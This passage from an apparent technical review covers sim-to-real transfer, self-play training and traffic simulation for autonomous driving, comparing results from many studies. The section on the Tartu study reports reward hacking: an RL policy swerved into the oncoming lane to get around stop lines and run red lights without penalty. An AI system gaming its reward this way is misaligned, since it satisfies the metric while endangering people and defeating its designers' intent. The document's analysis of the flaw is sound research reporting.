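Osiński and colleagues tested ten kinds of model on nine routes totalling about 2.5 km. The car drove at 15 to 30 km/h among real traffic, and the safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky. The main score was the share of the distance the car drove by itself. The table compares the other nine with the basic model, which drove very well.

| Change from the basic model | Result on the road |
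| --- | --- |
| Fewer visual randomisations | worst of the ten |
| Fixed set of steering angles | strong side-to-side wobbling |
| Fixed angles, with a penalty on large network weights and less random exploration | wobbling almost gone |
| Free choice of angle, with the same weight penalty | slightly better |
| Labelled image only, without the camera image | slightly worse |
| Extra task of predicting distances | no improvement |
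| Choice of a nearby point to drive to, with separate outputs for each instruction | better turns |
| Random dynamics, no memory | weak |
| Random dynamics, with memory | slightly weaker still |

The more than 400 test drives come to fewer than five for each combination of model and route. The researchers also trained no more than four networks of each kind, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance. About half of the test scenarios had a counterpart among the CARLA maps built for training, so the experiment only partly tests driving on new streets.

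Reducing visual randomisation had a clearer effect. The model with less of it trained in one kind of weather, at low rendering quality and with unaltered camera images. It learned faster than the basic model in simulation, but did worse in a new simulated town with new weather and came last on the road. Because it lacked several kinds of variation at once, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

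The researchers randomised the dynamics by varying the target speed, the steering response, the delay and the noise in the car's measurements, but the results were disappointing. A model with memory did slightly worse than the one without, although it should have had an advantage because it can infer from the first few seconds how the car responds. The researchers suspect that the random values did not suit the real car, or that the network with memory had adapted too closely to the simulator.

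Simulator scores were also a poor guide to which policy to choose, because they had little connection with road scores among models that drove reasonably well. A better guide was how much each model's steering differed from a human driver's in each frame, which the researchers measured on seven of the routes. Models with smaller differences tended to drive further without help, though the researchers call this evidence statistically weak.

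### Two faults that came from the simulator

In early experiments, Osiński and colleagues trained policies in CARLA's first two towns, where all the road markings are double lines. When they ran these policies on real footage, the policies did not respond to single lines. Training on new maps with single lines solved the problem. Changing the weather or adding blur could not have solved it, because the lines in the images would still have been double.

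The other fault was in the reward, which encouraged the car to follow straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed the kerb, just as straight lines between widely spaced map nodes cut a curve. The policy learned to drive over the kerb in simulation, and it transferred well, so the real car did the same. The researchers noticed the mistake only after the road test.

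### Image translation

To solve the nine-metre problem, Wayve trained a network that translates between simulated and real images. Training it requires real photographs but no record of how anyone steered when they were taken. Each kind of image has an encoder *E*, which compresses it into a code, and a decoder *G*, which turns a code back into an image. The network translates a simulated image by encoding it and then decoding the result with the real-image decoder.

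No photograph shows exactly the same scene as a simulated image, so the program cannot compare a translation with a correct answer. It uses indirect checks instead. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish translations from genuine images, and the translator learns to fool it. This alone would allow the translator to turn a left-hand bend into a convincing picture of a right-hand one. Another check therefore translates the image *X* back again and penalises any difference from the original:

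$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \left\| X_{\text{sim}} - G_{\text{sim}}\big(E_{\text{real}}(G_{\text{real}}(E_{\text{sim}}(X_{\text{sim}})))\big) \right\|_1$$

The steering network takes as input the code shared by simulated and real images. It learned in simulation by imitating an automatic driver that followed the lane using exact positions. Random disturbances pushed the car about as it drove, so the training data included many recoveries. In the real car, the program encodes the camera image and passes the code to the same network.

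Bewley and colleagues compared this with simpler methods on their 250 m lane, at 10 km/h and without traffic. They stopped a test after one lap if the driver had to take over more than once.

| Method | Distance per intervention | Steering error on recorded real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the wheel straight | 23 m | 0.019 |
| Use the simulator-trained network unchanged | 9 m | 0.265 |
| Translate real images into simulated ones | 10 m | 0.261 |
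| Train on simulated images translated to look real | 28 m | 0.059 |
| Align the internal features of both kinds of image | 15 m | 0.032 |
| Translate and steer from a shared code | none in 3 km | 0.081 |

The difference in distance is too large to be chance, but the 3 km were twelve laps of one lane, and the unlabelled real images came from the same lane. The test shows that the method can adapt a policy to a known road, not that it can adapt one to real roads in general.

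The last column shows that results from recorded drives can be misleading. The only successful method had four times the steering error of keeping the wheel straight, which gives a low error because the lane is mostly straight. A measure that gave bends more weight also failed to rank the successful method first. These results make the link that Osiński and colleagues found between steering error and road performance look less dependable.

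Wayve also tested the car on quiet side streets in Cambridge with no other traffic. The car usually drove correctly when the image translation was accurate. When the translator rendered a parked car as pavement, the safety driver had to take over.

### Segmentation as an intermediate layer

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel by the type of thing it shows, such as road or tree. A simulated street and a real one look much more alike in this form, because the labels leave out texture and light. The labelled image in the Volkswagen experiment had three classes: road, road marking and everything else. The model that received only this image drove almost as well as the basic one, so the labels contained most of what it needed for steering.

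The network that produces the labels then has to handle the differences between simulated and real images. Osiński and colleagues trained theirs partly on real photographs labelled by people, including some from an area similar to the test routes, so their system did use real data, though not for learning to drive. Three classes were enough only because the simulated streets had no traffic. A pedestrian and a litter bin get the same label, though a driver should treat them very differently.

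*Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (So, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method that uses no real photographs. A network learned to label six classes from 200,000 randomised Unity images of each of three landscapes. The researchers then trained an off-road driving policy on the labels and tested it on recordings from a real vehicle. On one set of trails, its planned paths ended 0.29 from the goal on a normalised scale, compared with 0.45 for a policy trained directly on randomised images. The paths' direction also differed half as much from the human driver's.

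A conventional system with lidar matched the human's direction even more closely, but its paths ended further from the goal, at 0.65. The conclusion by So and colleagues that their policy performs as well as the conventional system seems fair for these short recorded scenes. In a demonstration on the real vehicle, the policy also steered around a rock. The network sometimes labelled shadows as objects, which caused problems.

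Other intermediate layers are possible. *Sim2Real-AD*, for example, uses a bird's-eye view on its Ford van.

### A wheelchair trained in AWSIM

Simple randomisation can still be enough for a small task. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, Amano and Azumi (2026) trained an electric wheelchair in AWSIM, a driving simulator built on Unity. They scanned a university corridor with lidar and rebuilt it from plain Unity blocks. Using camera images of 64 × 64 pixels, the wheelchair had to drive round a cardboard box to a blue square 4.5 m away, and succeeded if it got within 1 m of the square.

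Amano and Azumi used DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on those predictions. Training took 200,000 steps, equivalent to about five and a half hours of driving. The program varied the starting position, the location of the box, and the brightness, contrast and colour of the images. They had also adjusted the simulated wheelchair's physics to match recordings of the real one.

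The real wheelchair avoided the box in every trial, with no further training. It began to turn at different places when the box was 2 m and 3 m away, so it was responding to the box rather than repeating a memorised turn. Its path to the goal varied more than in simulation, which Amano and Azumi attribute partly to differences in light and materials. They do not give the number of trials and did not test a policy trained without randomisation.

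The wheelchair's top speed was 0.3 m/s, so at ten decisions per second it moved at most 3 cm between decisions. A car at 30 km/h would move 83 cm in the same interval. A policy that makes errors on a few images therefore has plenty of time to correct its course in the corridor, but much less on a street.

### Teachers with exact data and students with cameras

Self-play needs billions of steps, and running a large image network at every one of them is expensive. Developers can divide the work. A small teacher policy first learns by RL from exact positions, and a student with a camera then learns to reproduce the teacher's driving. If the student only studied the teacher's own drives, it would meet the usual problem of imitation and never learn to recover. With a method called DAgger, the student drives instead, and the teacher supplies the correct response for each situation the student gets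 into:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{S \sim d_{\text{student}}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\pi^{\theta}_{\text{student}}(O_{\text{camera}}(S)),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(O_{\text{exact}}(S))\big)\Big]$$

Here *S* is a situation from the student's own driving, *O* is what each policy observes of it, and the loss 𝓛 measures how much the policies' outputs differ.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* applies this in a simulator called Gigapixel. Gigapixel draws vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, lanes as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres, at about 50,000 agent-steps per second on one graphics processor. Training has three stages:

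1. A teacher with 2.7 million parameters trains for 25 billion steps on exact data, using Gigaflow's method.
2. The student drives every car in the box world for 150 million steps and learns from the teacher's answers.
3. The program pairs real photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same scenes. It retrains only the image-reading part of the student until a photograph produces nearly the same internal features and planned path as the drawing.

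In a comparison with a smaller network, learning from the teacher took about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images to reach the same score.

The researchers tested the adapted student in HUGSIM, which rebuilds real streets from camera footage. It scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving. A simpler network that plans a single path scored 33.2 when adapted and 20.7 when trained on human driving. The adapted version's score fell to 18.5 when the third stage matched only the planned paths, not the internal features, and to 15.8 when retraining in that stage could also change the part that plans the path.

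In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the human-trained version of the better network scored 32.5 and the student scored 21.6. The researchers found that the human-trained network tended to drive fast and so escaped the attacking cars, while the student gave way and got stuck. Across all the scenes, the student's average collision speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained network, so a developer might reasonably prefer the student despite its lower score in the hardest scenes.

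### TerraTransfer

*TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no rendered images. A teacher network learns to drive by self-play in TerraZero and condenses the road and surrounding vehicles into two lists of 64 numbers. A vision network pretrained on general images then learns to produce equivalent lists from a photograph, and the teacher's decision-making layers use them to drive the car.

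For each batch of scenes, the vision network (the student) learns to match how similar the teacher's lists of numbers are to one another, so it does not have to reproduce every number. The comparison uses only the 9 main directions of variation for roads and 13 for vehicles. A second loss penalises differences between the teacher's and the student's action probabilities. Training used about 51 hours of recordings that pair photographs with the positions of roads and vehicles, but did not use the human driver's path.

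In HUGSIM, the student scored 0.490 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teacher scored 0.520 with exact data, so replacing that data with photographs lowered the score by only 0.03. The best earlier system scored 0.452. The student's lead over that system is less certain, because the student's score did not rise steadily with more data. It was 0.461 with 60 per cent of the recordings and 0.445 with 80 per cent.

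These scores are not comparable with Gigapixel's, even after rescaling. Both papers also tested LTF, an older system trained by imitation, which scored 0.360 in TerraTransfer's tests and 23.7 out of 100 in Gigapixel's. UniAD, another such system, scored lower than LTF in TerraTransfer's tests but higher in Gigapixel's. Xiong and colleagues used 88 scenes from one dataset and changed two parts of the score, because their policy chooses one action at a time instead of planning a path.

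### Self-play directly from images

A teacher with exact data can also mislead the student by reacting to things that don't appear in the student's camera image. If the teacher brakes for a car hidden behind a lorry, the student's image shows only the lorry, so the student cannot tell when braking is right. It may learn to brake for lorries in general, or not to brake at all.

*Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training without a teacher. Its simulator draws flat-coloured boxes, lanes and walls at up to 500,000 agent-steps per second on one H100 processor, which is fast enough for RL from images. The policy, Alberti, receives four images of 96 × 54 pixels. It trained with PPO on CARLA maps for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km.

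The table compares it with two policies that trained for the same length of time on exact data. One of these policies does not receive information that a camera does not directly provide, such as the speeds of other cars.

| | All exact data | Reduced exact data | Camera images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA maps: at-fault collision rate | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| CARLA maps: red-light violation rate | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
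| Real street layouts: at-fault collision rate | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Real street layouts: off-road rate | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Real street layouts: goals reached | 72% | 59% | 86% |

The camera policy did worse on the CARLA maps, especially at traffic lights, which cover only a few pixels, but it did best on real layouts from Waymo's recordings. Yin and colleagues explain that drawn streets look similar on both kinds of map, while exact measurements such as lane spacing differ more. Each policy also drove among copies of itself, so some of the camera policy's lead may come from more careful traffic.

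To check how the policies responded to hidden road users, the researchers then removed one nearby road user at a time, 88,000 times in all, and measured how much the probability of braking changed. Removing a completely hidden road user changed the braking of the policy with exact data, but not that of the camera policy. At blind corners, the camera policy slowed down whether or not a car was coming, while the policy with exact data sped up when the corner was empty. It could tell that the corner was empty only from data that no real camera would supply.

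This is good evidence that training from images teaches a policy to account for what the images don't show. It doesn't tell us how the policy would handle real photographs, because the same program drew the images for the Waymo layouts. Yin and colleagues leave the use of real photographs to future work. Gigapixel and TerraTransfer use real photographs, but both were tested only in simulation.

### Scenes rebuilt from real footage

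A simulator can also start from real images. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe a simple way to do this at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software. A program estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, then redraws the image as it would look from a slightly different position. If the camera moves sideways by Δ, a point at distance *z* moves across the image by

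$$u = \frac{f\,\Delta}{z}$$

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a shift of 1 m, a parked car 10 m away moves by 100 pixels. If the program wrongly estimates the distance as 12 m, it moves the car by only 83. With a shift of 4 m, the error grows from 17 to 67 pixels.

Goff and colleagues therefore usually keep the simulated car within 4 m of the recorded position. Even within that range, the program has to generate whatever the original view did not show, and at night it renders reflections and headlight beams incorrectly. Other cars also cannot react if the simulated car swerves.

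Because the faults grow with distance from the recorded path, a policy can learn to steer back by the size of the smears without looking at the road. This would not work on a real road, where there are no smears. To prevent the policy from learning this, the company adds noise that limits the information from the image-reading network to about 700 bits, which leaves less room for such details.

HUGSIM uses Gaussian splatting, a more elaborate method that represents a street as many small, semi-transparent blobs fitted to the footage. It can draw new views of the whole scene, but views away from the recorded path still have faults. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026) lists floating fragments, missing backgrounds and smeared road users, and uses an image generator to repair them. Repairs to areas the footage doesn't show can look plausible but be inaccurate.

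Rebuilt scenes can be combined with an ordinary simulator. In *CARLA-GS* (2026), CARLA calculates how the vehicles move and the rebuilt scene supplies the images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) tests this approach by comparing a real drive in a Volkswagen Passat with the same drive in plain CARLA and in CARLA with images from the rebuilt scene.

The main drawback of rebuilt streets is that they are slow to render. Gigapixel draws images about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM, so billions of steps of self-play in rebuilt streets are still impractical.

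### Generated video

A video world model generates each new camera image from the previous images and the car's movement. comma.ai trained one on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings and used it as a second simulator. In both simulators, the policy learned from a planning network that also received a later part of the drive, so the network could always plan a path back to where the human driver ended up.

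Goff and colleagues compared policies trained in the two simulators with one trained only to imitate recordings. They ran the driving tests in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator.

| Training | Returned to a good lane position | Completed lane changes | Path error on recorded drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Redrawn footage | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
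| Generated video | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

As in Wayve's experiment, the policy with the lower error on recorded drives was not the one that drove better. The company released both simulator-trained policies to 500 users for about two months. Over about 87,000 trips, drivers used the system for 48 per cent of the distance with the policy trained on redrawn footage and 52 per cent with the one trained on generated video. This is far more real driving than in the other experiments with camera policies described here. But the policies only steered, while cruise control set the speed. Drivers had to supervise the system and chose when to use it, so the figures show that people found it useful but do not measure how safely it drove.

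Generated video also contains errors when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. When Goff and colleagues set their model to move the car half a metre sideways over 25 frames, the images showed a smaller shift. A policy trained on such images could learn to make corrections of the wrong size.

Errors can also build up because the model bases each image on earlier ones it generated. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how this gets worse in closed loop, where the policy makes decisions from generated images and those decisions take the video further from anything in the recording. As a remedy, comma.ai added noise to some of the earlier images during training so that the model learned to continue from imperfect ones. *HorizonDrive* (2026) reports that its roads and lanes stay coherent over long closed-loop drives, but supports this with example images, not a measured error.

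The generator must also match the real car's cameras and respond quickly. According to *ZYT-World* (2026), generated images should match those cameras in number, position, resolution and pixel statistics, or the policy will make perception errors. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) uses a map and the policy's planned path to control its video, and must finish each segment within a time limit. *BoschDreams-7V* updates the positions of lanes and vehicles every 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 36 km/h travels 8 m.

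Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes or near misses, so a video model trained on them learns little about such events. *ReSim* (2025) says that collecting varied examples of dangerous driving in the real world is infeasible. It therefore combines different kinds of data and applies a reward learned in simulation to real scenes. Even with realistic video, this approach needs a conventional simulator for driving mistakes that would be unsafe to make on a real road.

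## Other road users and traffic rules

A policy can follow the road perfectly and still crash because another driver does something that no car did in training. Simulators generally move the other cars in one of three ways, all of which *Driving is a Game* (2025) uses in its tests. The cars repeat recorded drives, follow a formula, or take their movements from a model that has learned to drive. Each kind of traffic can teach a policy something false:

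| Simulated traffic | How the cars move | What a policy can wrongly learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded paths | as they did in reality, whatever the policy does | other drivers never make room |
| Rule-based followers | by a formula for following the car ahead | other drivers brake at once for anyone who cuts in |
| Imitators of human drivers | by predictions learned from recordings | other cars drift into each other for no reason |
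| Copies of the policy | by the policy's own decisions | other drivers share its habits |

### Recorded paths and rule-based followers

A recorded car repeats its reactions to the original driver, whatever the policy does. If that driver crossed a junction at 8 m/s and the policy crosses it at 5 m/s, the recorded car behind may hit the policy's car. A policy penalised for every such collision would learn to hurry whenever a car is behind it. Recorded cars can also make driving too easy for the policy. One that slowed down to let the original driver in will slow down for the policy too, however abruptly the policy changes lanes.

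The usual rule-based alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead and the speed difference Δ*v* between them:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\big), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *v*₀ is the speed the driver wants, *a* the maximum acceleration, *b* a comfortable deceleration and *δ* usually 4. The desired gap *s*\* is the sum of a minimum distance *s*₀, the distance covered in time *T*, and an extra margin when the car is closing in on a slower one.

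An IDM car travelling at 10 m/s with *v*₀ = 15 m/s, *s*₀ = 2 m, *T* = 1.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 3 m/s² has a desired gap of 17 m behind a car at the same speed. If the policy's car pulls in only 8 m ahead at that speed, the IDM car immediately brakes at 7.4 m/s². If the policy's car is also 5 m/s slower, the formula gives 21.5 m/s², about twice what tyres with a friction coefficient of 1 can provide, unless the simulator caps it. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would by then be half a metre behind and still closing at 5 m/s. In the simulator, the policy avoids a crash that the same manoeuvre would cause on a real road.

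The basic model does not slow down for a car approaching from a side street, because it responds only to the car ahead in its own lane.

IDM traffic also makes some benchmarks easy. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) points out that PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes, scores 92 out of 100 on nuPlan's Val14 test. Gigaflow's score of 93.8 on the same test is therefore weak evidence that it can negotiate with other drivers.

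When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM cars with learned drivers that react to the policy, the scores of rule-based planners fell. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hagedorn and colleagues but attributes part of the drop to the scoring. Some measures compare the planner's path with the human driver's recorded path, which becomes harder to follow once the traffic reacts.

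### Learned drivers

SMART, a widely used imitation model, predicts the next movement of every road user in a scene. When Distelzweig and colleagues scored traffic for its resemblance to real driving, human recordings reached 0.80, SMART 0.74, IDM 0.67 and plain self-play 0.64. Despite this realism, in the tests for *SPACeR*, SMART's cars collided almost five times as often as cars trained by *SPACeR*'s own method.

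Self-play can also produce more realistic traffic than IDM if its designers add enough guidance. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained motorway traffic on invented scenes, using target speeds, two types of vehicle and a detailed reward. Their traffic was 13 per cent closer to real driving than IDM's by one measure and 20 per cent closer by another.

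To find out how much a planner depends on the traffic around it, Distelzweig and colleagues tested four planners in several kinds of traffic. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100, on 1,000 street scenes chosen for their many interactions:

| Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Recorded traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM, rule-based | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 |
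| PPO, trained by self-play | 45 | 59 | 47 | 37 |
| SMART, trained by imitation | 28 | 34 | 37 | 38 |
| PDM and PPO combined | 57 | 74 | 63 | 52 |

The PPO planner did best in traffic made up of copies of a self-play policy, and SMART did best in recorded human traffic, in each case the traffic most like the planner's training. Self-play traffic was somewhat easier for PDM too, so familiarity explains only part of the 14 points PPO gained when self-play traffic replaced IDM traffic. PDM did better with SMART's cars than with IDM's, contrary to what *nuPlan-R* would suggest, but it did slightly worse with SMART's cars on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. Whether IDM traffic inflates a planner's score therefore seems to depend on the scenes.

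More training did not remove PPO's dependence on familiar traffic. During 100 billion steps of self-play, its at-fault collision rate was close to zero in self-play traffic but about ten times higher in IDM traffic, with no steady improvement. A more detailed reward increased the difference. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that Gigaflow's randomised rewards can produce a policy that copes with varied traffic, but note that this took a large amount of training.

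### Self-play on the map of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy in a real car in Tartu, so in their August 2026 study they trained one on an HD map of the city. The map has 436 km of lanes, including narrow residential streets, roundabouts and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. It records give-way and stop signs as the same kind of line. Because give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, the researchers treated every such line as a give-way line, where a car must yield but need not stop if the way is clear.

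Each episode lasts 20 to 40 seconds and takes place in a 200 m by 200 m square. The program places 32 agents, from bicycles to buses, and parks a tenth of them at the roadside. It also adds as many as 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians, who cross the road along fixed paths at crosswalks and elsewhere. All traffic lights are off in half the episodes and change at random in the rest, with each colour lasting at most ten seconds.

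The main rewards are listed below. The program draws the values of *C* separately for each agent and each type of event, and each agent observes its own values.

| Event | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Reaching a waypoint, on average 5 seconds' drive from the last | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge at *v* m/s | −*C*(1 + 0.1*v*), with *C* from 0 to 1 |
| Crossing a stop line while its light is red | −*C*, with *C* from 0 to 1 |
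| Accelerating, braking or cornering at over 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per step |
| Facing against the direction of the lane | up to −0.025 per step |

Agents also receive small rewards for moving and for staying near the middle of the lane. In the tests, the researchers set every *C* to its maximum, so a collision at 10 m/s lost the agent 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. During training, the penalty for running a red light was smaller than the reward for a single waypoint for a quarter of the agents. The reward had no term for giving way at a stop line or letting a pedestrian cross.

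The program hid three more values from the agents. For each car, it drew a friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and multiplied the steering and acceleration commands by random gains between 0.9 and 1.1. A car that entered a bend too fast ran wide. Gigaflow also varied how its cars responded, but it gave its agents the values.

The researchers trained two networks, Deep Sets and a Transformer, for 8 to 10 days each on one graphics processor. Deep Sets condenses each group of observed objects into a short list of numbers and has a memory. The Transformer relates every object to every other but uses only current observations. Both have about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The Transformer runs more slowly and completed only 57 years of driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets.

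### Low scores with few collisions

Neither network came close to Gigaflow in the CARLA simulator. The table gives driving scores out of 100:

| CARLA routes | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for offences. On the Leaderboard routes, the Transformer completed 84 per cent of the distance, but its offences cut the score by more than half. Most of the offences concerned traffic rules, and collisions were not the main reason for the reduction. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. The comparison favours Gigaflow because it had trained on variants of CARLA's maps.

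The policies left the planned route in 45 per cent of the scenarios, often because stopped cars blocked the way to the next waypoint. They got stuck in 17 per cent. Sometimes a policy pulled out to pass a car and met an oncoming one, and both cars braked and stayed where they were. If a copy of the policy had been driving the oncoming car, it too would have been rewarded for reaching waypoints, and so for clearing the road, but CARLA's cars do not learn from rewards.

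On Waymo's recorded street layouts with IDM traffic, the Transformer collided in 2.2 per cent of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43 per cent. The researchers examined 56 failures, including scenes where the car hit the road edge. In 11 per cent of the 56, the car moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. In another 13 per cent, it left too little room when passing. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other drivers to cooperate among the likely causes of the gap.

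### Red lights

The researchers watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA. In about 84 per cent, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red and was still entering the junction. The Tartu simulator penalises a car only for touching the line while the light is red, but CARLA also counts a violation if the car has not fully entered the junction when the light turns red. These violations reflect that difference in definition, and a policy trained under CARLA's definition might well have avoided them.

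The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. Stop lines in the Tartu simulator span only the lane leading into the junction, so the policy swerved round them into the oncoming lane and ran the red light without a penalty.

The reward formula penalizes this detour only lightly. If the simulator compares the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane, the car loses about 0.25 points for each second it spends there at the test settings, compared with 1 point for crossing the red line. Waiting would avoid both penalties but delay every later waypoint. The detour can therefore give the highest return, even though the car still runs the light and also risks a head-on collision.

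Sisask and colleagues suggest a further penalty for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses. They found it interesting that Gigaflow's agents rarely ran red lights, because as far as they know Gigaflow models the lights and the reward very similarly to their own work.

### Stop lines and pedestrians

The policy's behaviour at stop signs also follows from the reward. In 62 per cent of 117 violations, no other car was present or none required the policy to yield, so stopping would have earned it no reward. In 24 per cent, it stopped for another car, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

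To test which car gives way, the researchers built 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which one car approaches on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. Both would arrive at the same moment if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of cases. With so few scenes, that figure is compatible with an even split. When the researchers hid the stop lines, which car gave way changed in only one scene.

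Copies of one policy can settle who goes first by any signal they both observe, such as which car is slightly ahead. The collision penalty applies to both cars, so it encourages them to agree but not to follow the law. This works as long as every driver uses the same signal. But a human on the main road expects the side-road car to wait, so the two may crash if a policy-driven car pulls out from the side road. If the policy-driven car is on the main road and stops, the human may stop as well, and both lose time.

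Penalising only the driver at fault might correct this. Qiu and colleagues do so on motorways, where their program assigns fault to the car behind if one is clearly behind the other, and they found this important for stable training. At a junction, the program would have to determine which car had priority. Wu and colleagues enforce stop signs in TerraZero by requiring each car to stay below a set speed for a random length of time. That can teach a policy to stop, but not which of two waiting cars should go first.

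The Transformer responded inconsistently to pedestrians. When one stood waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front in 15 per cent. The reward favours passing behind because this avoids a collision with little delay. The pedestrians in training never hesitated or turned back, but a real one might on seeing a car that does not slow down. The policy's input also leaves out each object's type, so it has to recognise pedestrians by size and speed.

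The car learned to follow some rules without a specific reward for doing so. When it started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time in 127 of 128 scenes. But it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which would leave a human driver behind it little time to react.

### More scale or human examples

Sisask and colleagues propose combining larger models and longer training with explicit guidance on traffic rules, through better rewards or human examples. Other researchers disagree about how much scale and rewards can achieve on their own.

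Gigaflow is the best evidence for the value of scale and rewards. Its policy, with ten times as many parameters and far more training, followed CARLA's traffic rules almost perfectly. TerraZero also used no human driving data, and its simulated cars resembled real traffic about as closely as those of SPACeR, which learns from human driving. TerraZero scored 0.740 and SPACeR 0.741 on the same realism test, and TerraZero's cars collided less often.

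Cornelisse and colleagues object that a designer has to anticipate every habit that matters. A policy rewarded only for arriving safely may drive there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, and Gigaflow needed nine individually tuned reward terms to drive naturally. Such terms can be hard to write. The Tartu researchers, for example, have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line.

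A policy might learn this from recordings of people who yield, without a formula. Half an hour of such recordings reduced collisions in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, but a lower collision rate does not show that a policy gives way to the right car. The Tartu policies avoided collisions while ignoring priority. Repeating the 63 junction scenes with and without human data would be much more informative.

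### How SPACeR keeps self-play close to human driving

*SPACeR* uses an imitator as a reference during self-play. The reference model, CAT-K, is a version of SMART trained further in closed loop. It has 3.2 million parameters and takes the whole scene as input. At each step, it assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements for every car. The policy has 65,000 parameters and chooses from the same 200 movements, but it observes only what is within 50 m of its own car.

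Training can use the reference in two ways. It can add a reward for each action *a* that the reference considers likely in situation *s*, and it can penalise differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

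Here *r*ᵗᵃˢᵏ covers goals, collisions and leaving the road, *o* is the policy's observation, *L* is the PPO objective, and *α* and *β* set the strength of the two terms. The divergence *D* is the measure Cornelisse and colleagues use, with the two networks swapped, so it grows most when the policy often does something that people rarely do. Since all the cars in training share the policy, the other cars also come to drive more like people.

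The policies trained for a billion steps on 10,000 Waymo scenes. The table shows how closely each method's cars resembled real ones and how many scenes it could simulate per second:

| Method | Realism | Scenes per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play with PPO | 0.710 | 212 |
| Self-play with a simpler imitator as reference | 0.716 | 212 |
| *SPACeR* | 0.741 | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 22.5 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 | 22.5 |

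The divergence penalty accounts for most of the gain. In a separate comparison, training on the task alone scored 0.70, adding only the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, and adding only the divergence penalty gave 0.73. Rewarding likely actions pushes every car towards the most common choice, which makes the traffic less varied. With the penalty in place, removing the reward for reaching the goal raised the score slightly to 0.74. Cars rewarded for reaching a goal tend to accelerate unnaturally to get there sooner.

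The reference model does not have to be very good. With a reference of only 300,000 parameters that scored 0.64 itself, the policy still reached 0.73. This supports the developers' view that the reference is a loose guide and that self-play corrects many of its mistakes.

Human examples made a clearer difference for pedestrians and cyclists. *SPACeR* scored 0.729 for them, compared with 0.688 for TerraZero and 0.648 for plain self-play. But *SPACeR* notes that the test does not check whether pedestrians use crosswalks or stay on the pavement.

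Its scores for cars have limits too, because the test compares each car with a recording. In one example, the recorded driver turned into a car park, and the simulated car received a low score for driving straight on, which was legal. Where sensor errors made two recorded cars appear to collide, a simulated car lost points for avoiding the collision. A difference of 0.001 between TerraZero and *SPACeR* therefore does not show which would be the better driver.

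### Rules and habits in other countries

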